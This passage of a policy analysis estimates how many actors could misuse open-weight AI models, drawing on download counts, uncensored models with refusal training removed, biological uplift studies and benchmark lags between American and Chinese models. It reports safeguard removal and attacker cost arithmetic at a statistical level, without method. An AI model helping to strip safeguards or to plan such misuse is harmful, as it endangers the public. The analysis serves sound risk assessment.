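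Bhandari and colleagues still used 20 days of data to forecast that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, would be downloaded 1.3 billion times within 75 days. In September 2025, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the figure at 10.9 million. The forecast was over a hundred times too high, even though the later count included several months beyond the 75 days.

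### Deepfake generators

The name of a derivative model made for deepfakes often shows its purpose. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied downloadable models that generate pictures of particular real people. They collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site launched in November 2022.

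The researchers identified 2,804 uploaders. One account published 975 of the models, and about half the uploaders published only one. Downloads outnumbered uploaders by more than 5,000 to one, so a fairly small group that extends models can supply a much larger group that only copies them.

The size of the larger group is uncertain. There were about 15 million downloaders if each took one model, but only about 150,000 if they took 100 on average. Hawkins and colleagues had no data that could settle this. They also counted only public models, not those shared in private groups, and they point out that one copy can produce an unlimited number of images.

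Intent is easier to judge for these models than for a general language model, though still not easy. In a smaller, hand-labelled sample of about 2,000 deepfake models, 96% depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that the subjects had consented. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The second figure probably understates how many were meant for sexual use, since Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people and uploaders therefore have a reason to avoid such words.

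A person with one of these models needs little else to make an abusive image, so nearly everyone who has one is a capable actor. The number of people who have one is therefore much more informative than it would be for a chemical weapon.

### Models without safeguards

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. People who have the weights can undo this training, and many publish the modified models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts produced them, and 61% of those accounts produced only one.

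The same search found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, an average of 2.4 per original. With some merged models and datasets, the total came to 12,360 repositories, more than three times the number of originals. The AI model GPT-5 sorted the repositories into these groups, so some are probably misclassified.

Other counts use different definitions. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made with one technique in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. That is more than the 3,471 originals for all techniques, presumably because the listing includes repackaged copies and is slightly later. Bahrad Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and found that the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads.

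The number of such models has grown quickly, but this is poor evidence that more people want to do harm. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 originals a month before a program that automates the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. The program made the work much easier, which would raise both figures even if nobody's intentions had changed.

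Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it lacks. About 41% of the repositories contain models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer. Many such models would be of little use to someone planning a serious attack, even without refusals.

The counts can also fall when the number of holders does not. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. People who had already downloaded those models still have them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that there is no reliable way to prevent people from using or sharing existing copies.

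The programs that people build on these models give a better indication of purpose. 10a Labs found 1,643 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Michigan Public mentions legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. The number of malicious programs doesn't show how many people make or use them, because one person may have written several, a popular one may have thousands of users, and some may have none.

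### CAISI's use of download counts

The American government uses download counts too. The mandate of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal centre that evaluates AI models, includes assessing how widely people adopt foreign AI. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* stated that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

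A rise of nearly 1,000% means that the figure became almost 11 times as large. It doesn't show how large the figure was, since growth from 100,000 to 1.1 million is the same percentage as growth from 10 million to 110 million. The rise also looks dramatic because it is measured from the month when R1 made DeepSeek famous. The percentage is good evidence that interest in DeepSeek grew quickly, but it cannot be converted into a number of holders.

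CAISI made a more careful comparison in December, after Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads after one month as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. These ratios imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

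The comparison uses the same site and the same length of time, so some of the counting errors should roughly cancel. Model size still affects the counts. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters receive about 75% of downloads, partly because far more people can run them, so they also compare each model with others of similar size and age. By that measure, the larger version of gpt-oss had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for its size.

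CAISI also looked at requests to models running on other companies' servers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 through OpenRouter in its first four weeks. The people who sent those queries used the model but did not necessarily hold a copy of it.

CAISI wanted to know how much the world is coming to rely on Chinese AI, and popularity is a reasonable measure of that. It is a much less suitable measure of how many people might misuse a model.

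### Why popularity is not a count of dangerous actors

The most downloaded models are often not the most capable. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, yet it had a tenth of R1's early downloads. BERT, a text-analysis model that Google released in 2018, cannot hold a conversation, but Longpre and colleagues found that it was among the most downloaded models of all time. Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. A specialised biological model with a few hundred downloads could matter more to a threat assessment than any of the most downloaded models.

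Dangerous actors are also too few to affect the total. Suppose 12 of the 120,000 holders in the middle estimate would try to cause serious harm. If that number doubled to 24, the threat might double while the number of holders rose by 0.01%. No analyst could detect this in a figure that Hugging Face may revise by 10% within a week. A popular online course could add 100,000 students to the holders without adding anyone dangerous. An actor who wants to avoid attention needs only one copy, which may come from a friend or another website.

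The number of holders sets an upper limit on how many willing actors are working from a copy. For a popular model, a limit of several hundred thousand rules out very little. The limit is more useful when a developer withdraws a model soon after release and the server's records show that only 40 actors downloaded it. If none of them passed it on, an investigator could try to identify every holder.

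## Who can do harm with a copy

Many people who have a copy of a dangerous model could not cause serious harm with it, and some people who could do so have not downloaded it. Analysts therefore have to count holders separately from capable actors, meaning those who could carry out the harm with the model and their other resources. To decide who is capable, an analyst has to specify the harm, the time available and the minimum chance of success. Whether a group with a 1% chance of success over ten years counts as capable depends on these choices. Most capable actors are probably professionals who would never attempt the harm.

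### Holders, hosted users and experts

Suppose someone downloads a model with two trillion parameters to a disk at home. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up two terabytes, and running them at a useful speed would take at least 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. This person holds a copy but can do almost nothing with it. The chips can be rented, so the main obstacle is money. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats this as a small obstacle for a thief, putting the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. That price seems to assume a busy server, and someone who rents 25 chips to ask a few questions would pay far more per token.

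Other people use the same model through a hosting company. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, points out that these users cannot access the weights. They therefore have no copy of the model, but some of them may be capable actors. If the host closes their accounts, users of an open-weight model may find another host.

An expert who could cause the harm without AI counts toward the total number of capable actors, but not toward the number the model added. If C₁ is the number of capable actors with the model available, and C₀ is the number there would be without it, the model added C₁ − C₀.

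In an invented example, a model has 100,000 holders, 300 of whom are capable actors, and another 100 capable actors use it through a host. Of these 400, 240 are experts who would be capable without the model. Another 1,000 capable experts don't use it. So C₁ is 1,400, C₀ is 1,240, and the model has added 160 capable actors.

The subtraction counts only the people whom the model lifts over the threshold, so it misses any help that makes an existing expert faster or more reliable. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff, defines uplift similarly, as raising a novice's practical skill until they can do the work competently.

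### RAND's five classes

RAND's report on stealing model weights sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions for the theft of AI know-how.

| Class | Staff and skill | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
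| OC2 | One broadly capable professional with personal attack infrastructure | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, or an insider with fewer resources | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, espionage and physical operations, with state support | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
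| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and state infrastructure built over decades | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one actor can belong to several classes. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but there are only a handful of OC5 operations.

With such classes, an analyst can discard the holders who fall short of what a harm requires. If a particular attack takes ten professionals, several months and $1 million, the number of hobbyists with a copy hardly matters. The analyst can also give each class its own chance of success. RAND points out that many attempts make it likelier that at least one succeeds. For *n* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

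1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 500 amateur attempts each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. For five state operations with a 50% chance each, the figure is 97%. A count of 505 attempts would not show that the five state operations matter almost as much as the 500 amateur attempts.

RAND combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification. OC3, for example, includes both a ten-person criminal gang and a single employee with access to the company's secrets. Which class can carry out an attack also depends on the target. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several methods of theft as feasible even for OC1, because these methods exploit the defender's mistakes.

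The scale also measures the skills of hackers and spies, which may be irrelevant to other harms. A virologist with $1,000 belongs in OC1 by budget, but she has biological expertise that a criminal hacking group in OC3 probably lacks. An analyst who uses the classes for biological threats can keep the budgets and staff numbers but has to rewrite the skill descriptions.

### Whether expertise limits the count

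Biological harm is where skill seems likeliest to keep the number of capable actors low. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires practical laboratory skill.
2. Only training and practice produce that skill, and neither written instructions nor an AI model can replace them.
3. Each skilled person works for at most one actor.
4. Few people have the skill.

The first three premises imply that capable actors cannot outnumber skilled people, however many people download a model. The fourth premise makes this limit low. The third is accurate enough for a rough count. Most of the disagreement is about the second and fourth.

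Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put a number on the fourth premise in testimony to a congressional subcommittee. Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, started from international education records, which show that over two million people had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or a related field in 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had training in a relevant laboratory technique, and that one in twenty of those were practised enough to produce a virus by following published instructions:

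2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

Only the two million figure comes from records. Esvelt presented the two shares as cautious assumptions and cited no survey for either. If one share is one in ten, the estimate becomes 10,000, and if both are, it becomes 20,000. He added that about as many research technicians and students may have the same skill.

By Esvelt's own account, these people could not start a pandemic with skill alone. They would also have to know of a virus that could cause one, and as far as he knew, nobody had access to a credible weapon of this kind in 2021. He was arguing against research that might identify such viruses, and his calculation did not involve language models. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he later projected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information they needed.

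Five thousand is much smaller than the download count of a popular model. But the limit holds only if the second premise is almost exactly true, because novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a million novices have a model and access to a laboratory. If the model makes one in 200 of them capable, it adds 5,000 people and doubles the total.

### Tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubted that a list of 40,000 molecules brought anyone close to a weapon, thinks counts based on formal training overstate how many people could make one. She argues that a weapons programme depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people cannot fully put into words, and needs more of it than any one person has.

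Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. She reports that the factory received samples and extensive instructions for an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had already developed, but its staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local conditions took three more years. The whole effort took five years, even with a superpower's money and trained staff.

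She explains such delays by distinguishing the knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have habits they may not notice. Teams share knowledge that no member has in full and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have ways of working that help or hinder learning. A doctorate is evidence only of individual knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found the same constraints in small programmes, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that secrecy makes them worse by restricting the spread of knowledge within the group.

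If she is right, the number of capable actors is well below 5,000, though she offers no figure of her own. Her examples are mostly programmes that had to manufacture, store and deliver a weapon. Esvelt was concerned with contagious agents, for which some of those stages may matter less, so relying on the Soviet experience may lead us to overestimate the difficulty of using such agents.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the emphasis on tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed difficult chemical work for a bomb, and argue that language models can put into words what such projects need to succeed. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes manage such work, but not how often, because nobody knows how many others tried and failed. Even when a model's advice is accurate, it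 is unclear how well a novice can follow it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions do not give them laboratory skills.

### A randomised trial

The research group Active Site tested the second premise in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

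The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core of a harmless stand-in for producing a virus. Staff gave them objectives and safety training but no technical instruction, and the judges did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants who used them were therefore in roughly the same position as someone with an unrestricted open-weight model of similar quality.

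Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet-only rate.

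So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

There were some signs of a benefit in the separate tasks, with the model group having higher success rates in four of the five. The difference was clearest in one core task, which 68.8% completed with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in that task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. One significant result among many comparisons is weak evidence, but the model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

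Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is the best estimate from the trial, though they chose the analysis after seeing the results.

Multiplying by 1.42 for each task in a longer project would be a mistake. For three tasks, this would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, whereas the researchers estimated 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The multiplication probably fails because the same able people tend to succeed at every task, and because AI helps with some tasks more than others.

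The number of capable people AI adds also depends on how many would succeed without it. If one novice in a thousand could succeed without AI, a million novices would include 1,000 capable people. Multiplying that number by 1.42 would add 420 people, while the ends of the interval would give a range from 260 fewer to 1,620 more.

In the internet group, five near-beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI or a teacher. This counts against the argument from expertise, because it suggests that some of the skill takes less training than experts assume. But the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks, so nobody had to acquire supplies or combine the steps into a complete project. The nine successful participants showed that they had some of the necessary skills, but a capable actor would need much more.

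Other findings support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. In one task, the models often gave wrong technical details, and participants who used them asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Heavy users of the models did no better than light users in the one task where the researchers compared them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching than by reading.

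### What the trial says about present models

Before the trial, computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that OpenAI's o3, which participants in the trial could use, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biological problems that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

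Both results can be right, because a successful experiment takes more than a correct answer. Zhang also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. Novices could therefore gain more as they learn to use AI, even if the models stay the same.

Hong's participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. The estimate of 1.42 applies to novices with four hours of training in AI who used those models, and later models could have an effect above its upper limit of 2.62. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced AI. Newer models may get fewer technical details wrong, which would remove one obstacle, but the manual work would remain. The internet group's success rate is still a useful baseline for similar tasks.

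No public laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. An analyst has to choose between on-screen tests of newer models, which probably overstate the practical benefit, and a laboratory trial of older ones, which probably understates it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how many actors are capable.

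A large effect in a new trial would not necessarily mean an equally large increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The trial also excluded people with more than a little laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users get more from a model because they can spot its errors and ask better questions. The students and technicians whom Esvelt left out of his 5,000 may therefore gain more than complete beginners, but the trial did not measure how much.

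## How far behind a rival's released models are

Governments often want to know how close a rival is to the frontier, and for AI the comparison is nearly always between American and Chinese developers. Analysts express the distance either as a *lag*, in months, or as a *gap in score*, the difference between two models' results on the same tests. If an American model scored 60 in January, and in September a newer American model scores 80 and a Chinese model scores 60, the gap is 20 points and the lag is eight months.

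The lag is more useful to a defender because three of the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of their main models. Once they catch up, anyone can download a model with the capability.

Håvard Tveit Ihle, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, distinguishes two lags in *How far behind are open models* (2026). The *backward-looking* lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which an analyst can calculate from past results. The *forward-looking* lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Defenders need the forward-looking lag, but it is a forecast, and nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

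### From test answers to a score

CAISI (2026), the American evaluation centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about 8 months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam statistics called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is a logistic function of the difference:

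p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance approaches 100% on much easier tasks and zero on much harder ones. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks. It gives equal weight to the five subjects, and to the benchmarks within each subject.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI scales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

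ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 (10^1.15) times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 61%, and if DeepSeek's is 90%, GPT-5.5's is 99%. Each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval is 420 to 500 points for the difference and 11 to 18 for the ratio of odds.

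The fourteenfold ratio applies to the odds of solving a single task, and the difference looks smaller over a whole test. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek an estimated 32%, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about five times as high. One reason is that a test mixes tasks of many difficulties. Suppose DeepSeek has a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest, and so scores about 25%. If GPT-5.5's odds were fourteen times as high on every task, it would score about 53%, and its odds over the whole test would be 3.3 times as high.

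CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. But it assumes that each model has one general ability, and DeepSeek's results were uneven. DeepSeek scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although its overall score is 800 and Opus 4.6's is 999. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The overall score averages over these strengths and weaknesses, so someone worried about cyberattacks would want a separate score for that subject.

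### From a score to months

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. For each country, it then draws a straight line through the frontier models, which it defines as those that beat every earlier model from that country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. If the American line is a + b × t, where t is the date and b is the number of points gained per month, a follower that releases a model of ability θ at time T has a lag of

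lag = T − (θ − a) / b

The last term is the date on which the American line passed θ.

OpenAI and DeepSeek released their two models a day apart. If GPT-5.5 lies exactly on the American line, a lag of 8 months means the line rises by 460 ÷ 8 = 57.5 points a month. At half that pace, the same 460-point gap would be a lag of 16 months. So the lag in months can change when the leader speeds up or slows down, even if the gap in score stays the same.

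The frontier improves by 57.5 points a month, so the error of 28 points in DeepSeek's score changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks. CAISI gives no interval for the lag itself, which also depends on how well a straight line describes the frontier. CAISI also found that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier, and this simpler comparison gives the same lag.

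### Results from April to December 2026

CAISI also calculated from the benchmark results DeepSeek chose to report that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old. The day before CAISI published its evaluation, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60 in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by a programmer using the name yaroslavvb, converts that company's scores into lags by finding the earliest closed model with the same score. For V4 Pro, that model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lag of 2.2 months.

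In late May, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The average gap on its index was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch's index also uses item response theory, but it estimates for each benchmark how sharply scores rise with ability. Individual models can differ widely from the average. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. Kimi K2.6's interval of 148.4 to 159.3 is wide enough to include GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

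Epoch found a longer lag between countries. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The figures differ partly because Meta, an American company, released some of the best early open models. When Ihle repeated his analysis with only Chinese open models, the results were almost the same from July 2024 onward, but the earlier lag was notably longer.

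Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The release dates imply lags of about six months overall and four in cyber. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were at most two months old. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

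The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of this kind, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, later in July. AISI estimated that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range comes mainly from two kinds of test and is not a confidence interval. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a many-step attack without help, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

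AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls outside the headline range on the network AISI describes in most detail. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI also warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

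Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, the two institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 reached the most serious outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average.

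UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited them to a few tests. They based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone, so the score has a wider interval than those of other models.

The blogger scaling01 estimated a lag for Kimi K3's general ability in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Because a new model rarely has exactly the same score as an older one, an analyst can measure back to the nearest American model above it, which gives a low estimate, or to the nearest one below it, which gives a high one. On Epoch's index these estimates were 4.4 and 5.3 months, and trend lines gave 6.1. All three use a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with the scores Epoch published in May, the low end of that interval gives a lag of about seven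 months and the high end about three, so the uncertainty in the score matters more than the choice among the three methods.

On Artificial Analysis's index, the same two comparisons gave only 1.2 and 1.6 months. That index is a weighted average of test scores, and scaling01 objects that it ignores how difficult each test is. The blogger also extended the Chinese trend line on Epoch's index to Mythos Preview's estimated score. The line reaches that score 11 months after Anthropic released the model, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. This forward-looking lag is roughly twice the backward-looking one and assumes that Chinese progress continues at the same pace.

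The table gives the three models' lags in months. Some come directly from the source, and others from the release dates of the models it judged similar.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 | 6 | – |
| CAISI, cyber only | – | 4 | – |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 | – |
| AISI, simulated network | over 7 | just under 7 | – |
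| Epoch's index, by scaling01 | – | – | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis's index, by yaroslavvb and scaling01 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Developer's own tests | 2 | up to 2 (coding) | – |

In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months. He cited export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. In December, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models had consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year.

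Analysts agree less on whether the lag is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's May chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while Artificial Analysis's shows it fairly steady. Ihle found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. yaroslavvb found that it peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. AISI found that it narrowed in cyber. These analysts used different tests, and the lag can shrink in one subject while it grows in another, so a claim that China is catching up or falling behind means little unless the test is specified.

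### The dispute over the tests

CAISI has not published PortBench's tasks, so outsiders cannot look for errors in them or judge whether they happen to suit American models. CAISI also belongs to a government with an interest in the result. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the commerce secretary said it was clear that "American AI dominates".

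CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select tests by their results. That would have prevented it from dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well, but not from choosing tests on which it expected Chinese models to do badly, and outsiders have only CAISI's word that it made the commitment. The suite also changed between reports. By July, CAISI had added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, its test of abstract reasoning, so the eight months for DeepSeek and the six for GLM-5.2 are not strictly comparable.

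Ihle, who does not work for CAISI, provides better support for its findings. He collected results from 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and CAISI had used few of the private ones. For each benchmark he set thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such crossings, he estimated a current lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

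The most likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to public tests or fail to remove the published questions from their training data. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Ihle says Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. He suspects the lag on real work is even longer, because developers also train on the general kinds of tasks in private tests.

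All three of Ihle's reasoning benchmarks were private, so he could not fully separate the effect of keeping a test private from the effect of its subject. To keep private questions secret, testers often use outside hosts to run Chinese models, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics test, which may have helped its models. These problems would all make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on machines it rented itself, and it checked its configuration by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on a science test.

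Developers' own comparisons can be weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 counted 24 that tested vision or multi-step computer tasks, and none that tested cyber, biology or chemistry. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could make the lag differ more between subjects. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a Chinese developer that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, but GLM-5.2 seems to have had a shorter lag in cyber than overall.

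Results also depend on how much text a model may process and which tools it can use. On its hardest software and cyber tests, CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per attempt, where text the model writes counts in full and text it reads counts for less. It gives every model the same budget and the same basic software for using tools, and follows the developer's recommended settings. Small choices in set-up still affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models because it did not try to maximise each one's performance. When it repeated its short tasks with 20 times the token limit, each open model still matched the same closed models.

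Equal token budgets are a fair way to compare ability, but an attacker's budget is in dollars. AISI estimates that a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 70 DeepSeek runs. If each DeepSeek run had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. A cheap model that is months behind could then do as much damage as an expensive one at the frontier. But if the cheap model's chance of success on each run is close to zero, the extra runs hardly help.

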